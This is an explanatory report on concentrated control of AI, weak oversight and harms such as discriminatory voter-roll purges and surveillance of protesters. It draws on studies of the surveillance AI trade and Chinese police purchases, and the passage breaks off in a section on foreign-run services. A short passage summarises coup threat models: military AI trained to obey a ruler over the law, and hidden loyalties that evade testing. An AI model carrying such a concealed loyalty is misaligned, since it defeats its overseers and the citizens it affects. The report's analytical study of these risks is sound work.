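# Concentrated control of AI and its effects on discrimination, elections and local conflict where oversight is weak

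## What is the risk, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. Police forces use them to recognise faces, welfare offices use them to pick out suspicious claims, and social media companies use them to choose which posts each user sees. Some researchers worry that when a small group controls AI systems in a place with little transparency and weak democratic checks, the systems can worsen discrimination, make elections easier to manipulate, and aggravate conflict between local communities.

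The claim links two conditions to three harms. The first condition is *concentrated control*, which means that a small group decides how to build, configure or use an AI system and others cannot inspect or overrule the group's decisions. Configuring a system can matter as much as building it, because whoever chooses the score that triggers a fraud detector's alarm decides how many people fall under suspicion. The second condition is weak *oversight*, which is the power of courts, legislatures, journalists, auditors and voters to see what officials do and correct it. A *weakly governed region* is a country, or part of one, where oversight is weak, even if the state is capable in other respects.

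These conditions often occur together, but not always. A defence ministry in a country with active courts may run a secret system that no judge sees. Thousands of unconnected people may use the same free image generator in a country whose courts do nothing.

Discrimination means treating people worse because of the group they belong to. A system can discriminate without any record of the group by using a *proxy*, a piece of data such as a name's spelling or a home district that can stand in for ethnicity or religion. Election manipulation covers interference with who may vote, what voters hear, who dares to campaign and how officials count votes. Local conflict means violence, or a serious threat of it, between communities that live near each other. All three harms are much older than computers, so the claim depends on what AI adds to them.

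### Where the claim comes from

The reasoning about small groups comes from recent writing on AI and power. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that large undertakings have needed the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, and somebody has to convince them all that the work is at least acceptable. If AI does the work, fewer people have to be convinced. The essay is mostly about future systems far stronger than today's, including their possible use in coups. It acknowledges that power might stay spread out, for instance if commercial competition keeps equally capable AI in many hands.

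Much of the evidence comes from an older literature on digital repression. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, use that term for the use of the internet, social media and AI to repress citizens and maintain political control. They point out that digital surveillance needs far fewer people than East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, which had roughly one spy for every 66 citizens. Most dictatorships could never build an apparatus of that size. In data covering many autocracies, they found that digital repression lowered the risk of protest. It also went together with more torture and imprisonment, so governments seem to add it to their older methods. Its association with longer-lasting rule was small and statistically insignificant. These results don't show whether AI sets one community against another, which is harder to determine from national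 data.

### What AI contributes

Four abilities matter for the claim: identifying people, scoring or sorting them, producing persuasive content, and ranking what people see. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and gives examples of identifying and scoring.

Identifying people means matching a face, voice or number plate to a name. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a face-recognition system, as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022, the authorities had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after identifying them through Sfera, according to reports that Sania and colleagues collected.

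Scoring or sorting means giving each person a number or a category that decides how officials treat them. Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, for example, looked for likely fraud in welfare applications. In testing, its developers found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The *false flag rate* is the share of people with nothing wrong in their case whom a system marks as suspect, and it can be tolerable overall but too high for a minority.

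AI can also produce persuasive text, audio, images and video. A *deepfake* is an image, video or audio recording that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Read's *How AI might impact democracy* cites AI-made audio in Slovakia that damaged the reputation of parties and candidates. A deepfake may be one person's prank or part of an *influence operation*, an organised and usually disguised effort to shift public opinion or behaviour.

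Many social media companies use *engagement ranking* to decide what people see in their feeds. It orders posts by how likely users are to react to them, so a rumour about a neighbouring community can reach more people than its correction because it makes more people angry. The person who makes a deepfake and the company that ranks it are usually separate and have different motives, which makes it harder to attribute the deepfake's effects to a single controller.

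As of late 2026, leading AI models write fluent, persuasive text and often finish computer tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI tools also imitate real voices and faces. The best *open-weight models*, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, are some months behind the strongest closed ones. But much of the harm in question does not require such advanced AI. In Xinjiang, a region of western China, police use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Sania and colleagues describe sophisticated computer vision feeding information into it, but the reports they draw on indicate that simple rules, not machine learning, determined whom the police detained.

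### Oversight and state capacity

"Weak governance" can mean that nobody can restrain the government, or that the government cannot get much done. The claim depends on the first meaning. *State capacity* is a government's ability to collect data, run systems and enforce decisions, and a state can have a lot of it while its citizens have almost no way to correct what it does.

The World Bank's governance ratings measure the two separately. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, define Voice and Accountability by whether citizens can choose their government, obtain information, and rely on oversight bodies and the media. Government Effectiveness covers the quality of public services, the civil service and policy. The ranks below come from the *G20* table for effectiveness and the *G20* table for accountability, both third-party copies of the Bank's scores.

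| Country | Rank for government effectiveness | Rank for voice and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 33rd | 175th |
| China | 53rd | 186th |
| South Africa | 129th | 55th |
| Argentina | 135th | 74th |

The exact positions are not very reliable. Both tables are labelled 2025, although the Bank's series ends in 2024, and South Africa's effectiveness score drops suspiciously far in a single year. The scores are also based on perceptions, taken from surveys and expert assessments. Still, the gaps are wide. China and Saudi Arabia have governments that observers consider competent but that citizens can barely hold to account, while South Africa and Argentina have roughly the reverse.

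Such splits are not the general rule, since Jiang and colleagues note that countries that do well on one dimension tend to do well on the others. But between 2004 and 2024, more governments became harder to restrain than became less able. About 12% of economies had a statistically significant fall in Voice and Accountability, against roughly 0.5% for Government Effectiveness.

A single overall score can hide this. The World Justice Project's *Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025) has a separate factor for constraints on government, which covers legislatures, courts, auditors, the media, punishment of official misconduct and lawful transfers of power. Its overall score combines those constraints with other factors, such as public order and the enforcement of regulations. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, ranks 37th on the overall score, and South Africa ranks 60th.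 The constraints factor is the relevant measure for the claim about AI.

Capacity still matters because it affects how far a tool reaches. In an interview with the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the political scientist Steven Feldstein argued that digital tools can transform repression in high-capacity states such as China and Russia. He expected a more limited effect in Bangladesh or Uganda, which lack disciplined security forces and people trained to interpret the information. Frantz and colleagues see capacity as less of an obstacle, because a government can buy the technology, train a small group of officials and begin. Both views have some merit, since a government can import cameras more easily than it can build a police force that acts promptly and accurately on the footage. AI that does more of the interpreting could narrow that gap. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024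 data)* (Feldstein, 2025) scores countries' digital repression separately from their capacity to carry it out.

Places with weak oversight are common. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. According to Democracy Without Borders' summary of the institute's figures, 74% of the world's population lives in the autocracies. National labels are only a rough guide to oversight. V-Dem counts India as an autocracy, while Feldstein placed it among weak or fragile democracies, and either label is an average across many institutions.

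For that reason, a region inside a democracy can count as weakly governed for one process. Britain has working courts and a free press, but its oversight of police facial recognition is thin. Sania and colleagues report that it regulates the technology through a patchwork of recommendations, and outside auditors found that the officers operating camera vans had wide freedom to judge what use was proportionate. The revision of a voter roll in an Indian state could also qualify, if the people it removes have no practical way to learn why or to appeal before polling day. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the developers of SlimmeCheck disclosed its pilot results, auditors examined it for bias, and city officials then scrapped it. It was the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled.

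### Who the controllers are

The most obvious controller is a ruling party or security agency, which can use force based on a system's output and often answers to no one outside the executive. In Xinjiang, officials enter reports on residents into the data platform and use its output to decide whom to detain.

An election authority has a narrower kind of control. It keeps the voter roll. If it uses software to look for duplicate or doubtful entries, it chooses the matching rules and decides what flagged voters must do to stay on the roll. Even a legally independent authority may be the only body able to inspect the software.

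Platform companies control ranking, and they may do so from another continent. Feldstein gave the example of the Philippines under President Rodrigo Duterte, whose government installed Chinese surveillance equipment in Manila but relied mainly on disinformation, most of it spread through Facebook, an American platform. The case shows that a government can exploit a system whose rules it does not set. Feldstein left open whether the surveillance supplier or the platform bore more responsibility.

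Foreign vendors and AI laboratories supply the technology. Frantz and colleagues cite a count of more than a dozen authoritarian regimes with surveillance technology from the Chinese firm Huawei, and reports that private Israeli companies sold espionage software to several others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that a fault in one of those services could affect many companies at once. A concentrated market does not by itself give a laboratory control over local uses, such as which neighbourhood a police chief watches, though the laboratory can refuse or cut off a customer.

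### Three tests

Three questions need separate answers in any case that people offer as evidence:

1. Was AI used?
2. Did it change the outcome?
3. Did concentrated control make the difference?

Claims that AI was used can be false. Officials and journalists may call an ordinary database "AI", and a politician may blame AI for something real. Read describes an Indian state politician who was recorded accusing party colleagues of corruption and said that AI had fabricated the recording. Experts thought the recording was probably genuine. Good evidence includes procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and testimony from people who ran the system, but it is scarcest where it is most needed. Sania and colleagues found that information about oversight and safeguards was most incomplete for the Chinese and Russian systems and for an Israeli military one. A lack of records from such places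 is therefore only weak evidence that nothing happened, though it shouldn't be taken as a sign of wrongdoing either.

Judging whether AI changed an outcome requires a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without it. A million views of a deepfake do not show that anyone voted differently, and a wrongly flagged name does no lasting harm if a clerk restores it the next day. Researchers can compare similar places with and without a tool, or the same place before and after, but elections and riots have many causes, so these comparisons rarely isolate the tool's effect. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, report that some observers thought AI influenced the many elections of 2024 less than people had feared. They add that technology affects elections through the wider political setting, which makes its own effect hard to measure.

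Even if AI was used and did damage, the damage might have been the same, or worse, with control in many hands, and this possibility is easy to overlook. Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States belong to a loose network of police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations. Sania and colleagues argue that this fragmentation makes the system hard to regulate because no one is clearly responsible for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions.

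This test can also be too easy to pass. In a weakly governed region, outsiders cannot overrule almost any official system, so showing that a few people controlled the tool adds little. A stricter test is whether the same tool, in the same place, would have done much less harm if a rival party, a court or an independent auditor had been able to see its settings and change them. If so, concentrated control mattered. If many unconnected users would have done the same damage with an open-weight model, the cause lies elsewhere.

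## Why would control by a few do more harm where oversight is weak?

A government that wants to strike opponents off the voter roll or break up a march has always needed clerks and police to do it, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the people concerned. In a country with active courts and a free press, their reluctance is one restraint among several. Where courts and the press do little, it may be almost the only one, so a ruler who can replace these people with AI removes more of the restraint on his power there than elsewhere.

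### Fewer people who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which relying on human security forces restrains how a government treats its population. A government can't badly mistreat its forces, or the part of the population they come from, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both restraints by making surveillance more pervasive and by allowing autonomous weapons to replace units that commanders have to persuade.

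The same paper also compares a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income. A rentier state depends less on its citizens and can pay for the loyalty of the elite and the army. Citizens can lose leverage without anyone plotting it, because officials adopt AI simply because it is cheaper and more obedient.

The harm can be deliberate, as in a coup. 80,000 Hours describes three ways AI could enable one: developers could train military AI to obey a head of state instead of the law, someone could build in a hidden loyalty that ordinary testing misses, or an attacker could hack many systems at once. Even without a technological advantage, a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other units not to intervene. 80,000 Hours also notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. A legislature or court that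 can demand to see a drone unit's command rules has some chance of finding out whom the drones obey, which otherwise perhaps only the people who wrote the rules would know.

Most of this is a forecast. Rose Hadshar, who has written about AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she would not worry much about extreme concentration of power if AI advanced no further. In that case, she would expect moderate concentration, within the range of historical precedent. AI has advanced a good deal since then, but armies and police forces still consist mostly of people.

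But people can stop acting as a check even when they keep their jobs. Sania and colleagues discuss Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommended people in Gaza as targets and had an error margin of 10%. The military said that analysts checked each target against international law and its own directives. According to investigative reports, they spent about 20 seconds on each one, confirming that the target was male. If the reports are accurate, the military lost most of the benefit of human review.

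*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents feel no attachment to a regime and could act against it. Citizens who lose their jobs to AI will also grow disaffected, which is dangerous for a government that justifies its rule by economic growth. This may well be right about how long such rulers last, but it offers little protection to a minority they mistreat in the meantime.

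### The same error everywhere

Human clerks make different mistakes. One rejects hyphenated surnames, another misreads a certain script, and a third is careless late in the day. These errors hurt people, but they vary from place to place. If one program checks every name in the country and can't match two spellings of the same surname, everyone with such a name is at risk of an error in every district. If the spelling varies mostly within one ethnic or religious group, it acts as a proxy for membership in that group, whose members then suffer most of the errors.

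Clerks can also share a prejudice and so make similar errors. The advantage of having many clerks depends on how much their errors differ.

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of one type. Buying from several suppliers may help less than one would hope, because their models can make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

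If *n* judges make errors of similar size, and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, the typical error of their average is √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*) times that of a single judge. For three judges with a correlation of 0.77, the average's typical error is about 92% of a single judge's, so consulting all three barely helps. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about 68%.

Spiro's models are now old, and forecasting isn't much like checking a register. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found something similar across many more models. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Some of the excess probably comes from tempting wrong answers. More accurate models shared more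 of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

For voter rolls, these findings matter mainly when an official reviews a doubtful name. Rechecking it with a second company's model may repeat the first model's mistake. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that outcomes can converge even when algorithms share only some components. For example, two quite different programs could make the same mistake because both rely on the same badly scanned list of names.

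Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people have exaggerated the danger. Their main example is hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm, and an applicant who comes second at one firm may come first at the next. They also show that a shared algorithm is not always more likely to shut out a whole social group. If no available algorithm ranks all of a group's members at the bottom, a single algorithm can't leave every member jobless, but a mixture of algorithms can.

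A voter roll, unlike a job market, has no fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if everyone above a fixed score gets in, people have a better chance when different algorithms do the scoring. A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. In it, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The employers were all filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

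However, a voter can't apply to 20 registers, so variety between districts gives nobody a second chance. A rejected voter gets one only by appealing to someone who judges the case by other means.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove. An auditor who discovers the surname fault can have it fixed in every district at once, which is much easier than retraining a thousand clerks. This advantage depends on an auditor being able to inspect the system. With good oversight, a central system could therefore treat minorities better than the clerks did, but under weak oversight it could repeat its fault for years.

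### Rules that outsiders cannot see

Secrecy makes errors harder to correct, whether or not anyone intended them. If a voter is told only that a computer gave her a high risk score, she doesn't know that the election office found two spellings of her father's name, so she doesn't know to bring a birth certificate, and her lawyer has little basis for a challenge. Secrecy also makes deliberate abuse easier to hide. The people who control the system can tighten the matching rule in a few districts shortly before a vote, and to outsiders the removals will look like routine maintenance.

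Officials have a fair reason to keep some rules private, since people can evade a rule they know. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules from a judge or auditor, who can read them in confidence.

Sania and colleagues argue that centralised systems suit authoritarian uses partly because fewer institutions can veto them. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data limits how organisations may handle, keep and transfer such data, but it exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement bodies, so it does not restrain police use of face recognition in Moscow's metro.

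Record-keeping rules help only if someone enforces them. American police officers have to log a reason when they search Flock Safety's number-plate data, but investigators found that many entries were too vague for an auditor to check.

### An invented example

Take an invented country with 8 million voters from a majority community and 2 million from a minority, all of them eligible. Its election authority runs software to find duplicate and ineligible entries. The software wrongly flags 3% of the majority and 6% of the minority, or 240,000 and 120,000 people. Anyone whose flag officials fail to correct before polling day cannot vote. For each group:

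Share who lose their vote = false flag rate × (1 − share of errors corrected)

| Errors that officials correct | Majority voters who lose out | Minority voters who lose out |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in both groups | 24,000 (0.3%) | 12,000 (0.6%) |
| 30% in both groups | 168,000 (2.1%) | 84,000 (4.2%) |
| 40% for the majority, 20% for the minority | 144,000 (1.8%) | 96,000 (4.8%) |

The software is the same in every row. When the correction rate falls from 90% to 30%, seven times as many people lose their vote. Minority voters remain twice as likely as majority voters to lose their vote, but the gap between the groups grows from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

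In the last row, officials correct errors less often for the minority, perhaps because its members live further from the office, have fewer documents or are afraid to complain. The gap widens to 3 points, even though fewer people lose out in total than in the row above (240,000 instead of 252,000). An election authority that published only the overall correction rate could truthfully report that it had risen from 30% to 33%, although 12,000 more minority voters had lost their vote.

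These losses might not change who wins nationally. Even in the last row, the minority's share of the electorate falls only from 20% to about 19.5%. But the removals could decide a close seat, particularly if they are concentrated there.

The example also assumes that weak oversight leads to fewer corrections, which would need evidence in a real case. And it leaves open how much concentrated control is to blame. Whoever sets the matching rule largely determines the 3% and the 6%, but they don't also determine how many errors go uncorrected if an independent court handles the appeals.

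### Reasons for doubt

Many weakly governed states may be unable to use AI well enough to do much harm with it. Matching software needs digital records, and officials have to act on the results. If the register is on paper and many villages have no street addresses, a list of suspicious names may be useless or go unread. Xinjiang's police platform, with its simple detention rules, suggests that even crude software can do much harm. But Sania and colleagues describe the platform as using biometric, medical, utility and location data, which a state with few trained staff would struggle to collect.

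Low state capacity can also make things worse. Flagging people takes much less work than hearing their appeals, so a poor state might manage the flagging but never get through the hearings. In the invented country, giving each of the 360,000 wrongly flagged voters a 20-minute hearing would take 120,000 hours of officials' time. A hundred officers working eight hours a day would need 150 working days, not counting hearings for people the software flagged correctly.

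Researchers could find out which effect is larger by studying one tool in both well-run and poorly run districts. They would need to count the tool's wrong flags, the flags officials acted on, and those they later reversed. If officials in the poorly run districts mostly ignored the output, AI would be less of a threat there than the argument implies.

Another reason for doubt is that simpler methods already work. A ruler who controls the count can announce a false result, and one who controls the police can arrest the leading opponent. Buying votes doesn't require software either. Sania and colleagues mention internet shutdowns and bans on news media as ways to control information without AI. In such places, AI might add very little harm even if it brings a great deal of surveillance equipment.

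This objection is strongest where oversight has disappeared altogether. In many countries, though, a ruler can't stuff ballot boxes openly without provoking protests or losing foreign support, but can revise the voter register without attracting much notice. If so, the harm from AI would be small where courts are strong, possibly small again where the ruler can simply invent the result, and largest somewhere in between.

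To judge whether AI added harm, researchers can compare a government's abuses before and after it adopted the tool. If ballot stuffing fell as software-based removals from the voter rolls rose, and about as many people lost an effective vote, AI changed little except the method. If the older abuses continued alongside the removals, AI probably added harm. Purchase records can help date the tool's adoption, but a government may adopt a tool because it expects a difficult election, which would make the tool look more harmful than it was.

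The third doubt concerns the alternative to concentrated control, in which many groups have AI. Each faction in a divided region can then fake recordings of its rivals, plan attacks and recruit more efficiently. Where the police protect nobody, a faction may also act first because it fears the others will. Hadshar acknowledged part of this problem when she told Qureshi that a tool that helps people coordinate would also help people planning a coup. She also thought such tools might let a broad majority push for its interests more quickly.

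Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, is more hopeful about open-source models and many small suppliers, which could keep a few companies from monopolising AI tools and data. But the essay is about wealth and political influence, and a market that limits the power of billionaires could still supply militias with AI tools.

Concentrated control is a more plausible cause of harm when officials make decisions about people than when someone spreads false content. A private faction can fake a politician's voice, but it can't lawfully remove a voter from the roll or issue an arrest warrant. Investigators could test the explanation by tracing who made the material that circulated before an outbreak of violence and checking whether they used a restricted tool or one that anybody could download. If attacks rose after a tool became freely available, and rival groups were all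 using it, wide access would explain them better than concentrated control would.

Finally, a central controller may be less dangerous than the local officials it restrains. Village clerks and police commanders can be corrupt, or belong to one side of a local feud. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a government run largely by AI might have less low-level corruption, because AI systems that remain under control don't take bribes or build their own local following. Suppose clerks in one district of the invented country wrongly removed 15% of minority voters and corrected half of those errors, so that 7.5% lost their vote. With the central software, that share would fall to 4.8%, even if only 20% of its errors were corrected.

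Minority voters would have good reason to prefer the software where local clerks are unfair or careless, but to fear it where clerks are fair and careful. A central government that is hostile to these voters can also use the software to override local officials who had been protecting them.

Researchers would therefore need data on wrongful removals in each district and community, before and after the change, because a national average can hide districts that moved in opposite directions. They would also need to know whose officials the central authority overruled. If it reversed removals only in districts run by its opponents, the average could improve while its allies kept making wrongful removals.

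## Who controls AI in weakly governed countries, and how did they get it?

Many governments with weak oversight bought their AI systems abroad, often on credit, or use services that foreign companies run. Control is therefore often divided between the government and its supplier. For example, the police may decide whom to search for with a camera network, while the supplier's engineers maintain it.

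Control of an AI system includes the powers to switch it off, change its rules (such as who is on a watchlist), and read its data. The table shows who usually has each power, though contracts differ and many are secret.

| System | Who can switch it off | Who can change its rules | Who can read its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported camera network | The agency that runs it; the supplier may be able to cripple it by withholding repairs | The agency, as far as the software allows | The agency, and sometimes the supplier's staff |
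| Software that an agency built itself | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Social media platform | The company; a government can block access in its own country | The company | The company; outsiders can collect public posts |
| AI model on a laboratory's computers | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory and the user |
| Open-weight model | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

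The table leaves out courts and legislatures because, where oversight is weak, they can rarely overrule the agencies and companies that have these powers.

### Camera networks bought on credit

A "safe city" or "smart city" system connects street cameras to a police command centre, usually with software that recognises faces or number plates. In CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited a 2026 report on these systems, said that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on them. The largest known buyers were Nigeria (over $470 million), Mauritius ($456 million) and Kenya ($219 million). The continent's total is probably much higher, since the report covered only 11 countries and governments often keep such spending secret.

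A typical purchase starts with a loan. In an example from Semafor, China Eximbank, a state bank, might lend $250 million for cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, Nyabiage reported in the *South China Morning Post*. But they compete with companies from Israel, South Korea and the United States, and Egypt adopted a package from the American company Honeywell, according to the Institute of Development Studies. Governments can also refuse, though Malawi was the only one of the five countries in an earlier study by the institute that had turned down the Chinese offer.

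Cheap credit makes a system affordable at first, but Wakabi said that buyers then depend on the supplier for maintenance, system management and upgrades. According to EPIC, an American privacy organisation, Huawei and Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecommunications company, were responsible for operating and maintaining part of the country's surveillance network. A supplier in that position could probably disable much of a network by withdrawing its engineers. Wakabi gave no example of a supplier doing this, and a company that hopes for more contracts has good reason not to.

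Suppliers may be more likely to use their access to help the buyer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) cites this report and one about Myanmar's camera system. The Ugandan and Zambian allegations concerned intercepted communications, so they are better evidence of how closely a supplier can work with its customer than of what AI can do.

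It is often unclear who else can read the data. Wakabi said that parliaments and the public rarely know how agencies store it or who has access. Since 2013, researchers have found flaws in Hikvision cameras that allow hackers to control them remotely. Some people think the flaws are a deliberate back door for the Chinese state, but EPIC notes that this is disputed. Either way, a skilled hacker anywhere could exploit the flaws.

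Domestic agencies still mostly control the systems day to day. According to Wakabi, Uganda and Zimbabwe use them to identify and monitor protesters and opposition leaders, and Mozambique has reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition is strong. Wakabi saw no compelling evidence that the systems had achieved their stated purposes, such as reducing crime, in any of the 11 countries. Wakabi runs an organisation that campaigns on digital policy. The examples don't show how many activists the police would have found without AI, but they suggest that control is concentrated if the police choose the targets and no parliament can check them.

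### The trade in surveillance AI

Beraja and colleagues tried to count such purchases made worldwide between 2008 and 2021. They began with the 1,300 sources in the bibliography of Feldstein's 2019 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on AI surveillance. Software extracted the buyer, seller and date from each text, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described an actual deal.

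The economists then searched the websites and news coverage of every company in Feldstein's report. This gave them another 15,351 sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. Because a report about surveillance states might feature an unusual set of companies, they repeated the search with 2,878 surveillance AI companies from a financial database. They ended up with 1,636 deals, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136 countries. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

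The paper classes the buyers' regimes by Polity score, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic governments to +10 for the most democratic. Countries scoring 7 or more count as mature democracies. The paper's tables class all others as weak democracies or autocracies, although its text at one point sets the limit for that group at "below 6". The averages below cover the 100 largest economies.

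| Import deals per country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies made more than twice as many deals to buy surveillance AI as the less democratic group, although it is commonly seen as something that mainly autocrats buy. But strong democracies are also richer on average and buy more of most advanced technology. China's share of the deals was much higher in the less democratic group, at about 26%, than in strong democracies, at 9%.

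To allow for general trading patterns, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. They used 16 categories from United Nations trade statistics. No category exists for AI, and the two kinds of data measure different things, so their main comparison was whether a pair of countries traded in a technology at all. Their basic model was:

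*trade* = β₀ + β₁ × *China* + β₂ × *AI* + β₃ × (*China* × *AI*) + controls

*Trade* is 1 if the exporter sold that technology to the importer and 0 if not. *China* and *AI* are also 1 or 0, and the controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. β₃ measures how much better China does in AI, relative to its other technologies, than other exporters do. It came to 0.474, an advantage of about 47 percentage points. The figure for the United States, the second-largest exporter, was more than 10 points lower.

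The same method gives a much smaller result for buyers. Weak democracies and autocracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other frontier technologies from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, leaving a difference of about 0.5 points. The finding that such regimes are "more likely" to import surveillance AI is therefore relative to their imports of other frontier technologies. Allowing for the size of their economies, they seem to have bought surveillance AI about as often as mature democracies did.

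China's own sales had a clearer political pattern. Relative to its other frontier exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. The United States showed almost no such difference. Countries that received more Chinese aid were not especially likely to buy Chinese AI, so aid doesn't seem to explain the pattern. American restraint doesn't seem to explain it either. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such sales, but the pattern also appeared, in weaker form, in deals made before the first of these limits began in 2018.

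### Unrest and what follows it

Beraja and colleagues also asked whether governments buy surveillance AI when they face unrest. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that extracts events from the world's news, and defined it broadly to include protests, violence, threats, investigations and expressions of disapproval.

In weak democracies and autocracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI that year. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 15 points (standard error 4.1). In versions of the analysis that allow for each country's own trend, the estimate is somewhat larger and the interval just excludes zero.

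Several other results make the link between unrest and imports more believable. Imports did not start rising before the unrest, and mature democracies did not import more after unrest. American deals didn't rise either, which suggests that the link isn't just the result of heavier news coverage inflating the counts of both unrest and deals.

Less democratic countries that bought more Chinese AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections fall further. It is unclear whether one caused the other. The cameras may have helped rulers weaken the opposition, or rulers who had already decided to weaken it may have bought cameras while doing so. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline "may be joint outcomes" of a move towards tighter control. Imports of Chinese weapons followed unrest in a similar way, which fits this interpretation. Elections also worsened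 in countries that bought American AI during unrest, which fits it too, although that estimate is less precise.

The same problem affects the paper's most striking comparison. Of 21 less democratic countries with above-median AI imports during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 with lower imports. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this unusual about one time in five.

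The data also include contract values for only about 5% of deals, so a small pilot and a national network may count the same. Most of the sources are public announcements, and secret purchases aren't announced. The data don't show how police used the equipment or whether it worked. A Polity score, like other national labels, doesn't show whether a court or auditor could inspect a particular system. The period covered ends before governments had access to today's language models.

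### What police gained in China

An earlier study by the same group, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), provides better evidence that surveillance AI can change outcomes. It matched protests and other unrest across China with local police purchases of face recognition. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and almost 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. After unrest, local police bought more face recognition and high-resolution cameras, mostly within the next quarter.

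Police buy face recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if the technology causes protests. To test whether the purchases reduced later unrest, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't influence. Weather that usually brings protests led to less unrest where police had already acquired more face recognition. AI that other parts of government had bought made no such difference.

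This counterfactual is reasonably convincing, and the technology it concerns is now fairly old. Police agencies that had bought more AI hired fewer staff afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. That fits the argument that AI lets governments manage with fewer people who might refuse orders, though they still need some staff.

The study also helps explain why China exports so much AI. Two years after their first contract with police in an area with recent unrest, AI companies had produced about 49% more software. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Demand from Chinese police thus helped create products that other governments could buy.

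However, Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Fewer protests can also come with harsher treatment of activists. Xu (2020) found that digital surveillance in Chinese counties increased public security spending and arrests of political activists.

The technology may not work as well for foreign buyers, since few of them have China's trained police and detailed records. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis on Chinese surveillance exports and protest, argues that scholars have substantially overstated how far China exports digital repression. However, autocracies that received large Huawei projects between 2000 and 2017 later filtered the internet and monitored social media more than similar countries without such projects, while democracies showed no consistent change. Most of those projects were for general telecommunications,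 so this is stronger evidence about the importance of oversight than about AI.

### Services that foreign companies run

Social media companies and AI laboratories have more control over their products than camera vendors do, because the systems run on the companies' own computers. A government that dislikes a platform's ranking rules can block the site or pressure the company, but it can't rewrite the rules itself.

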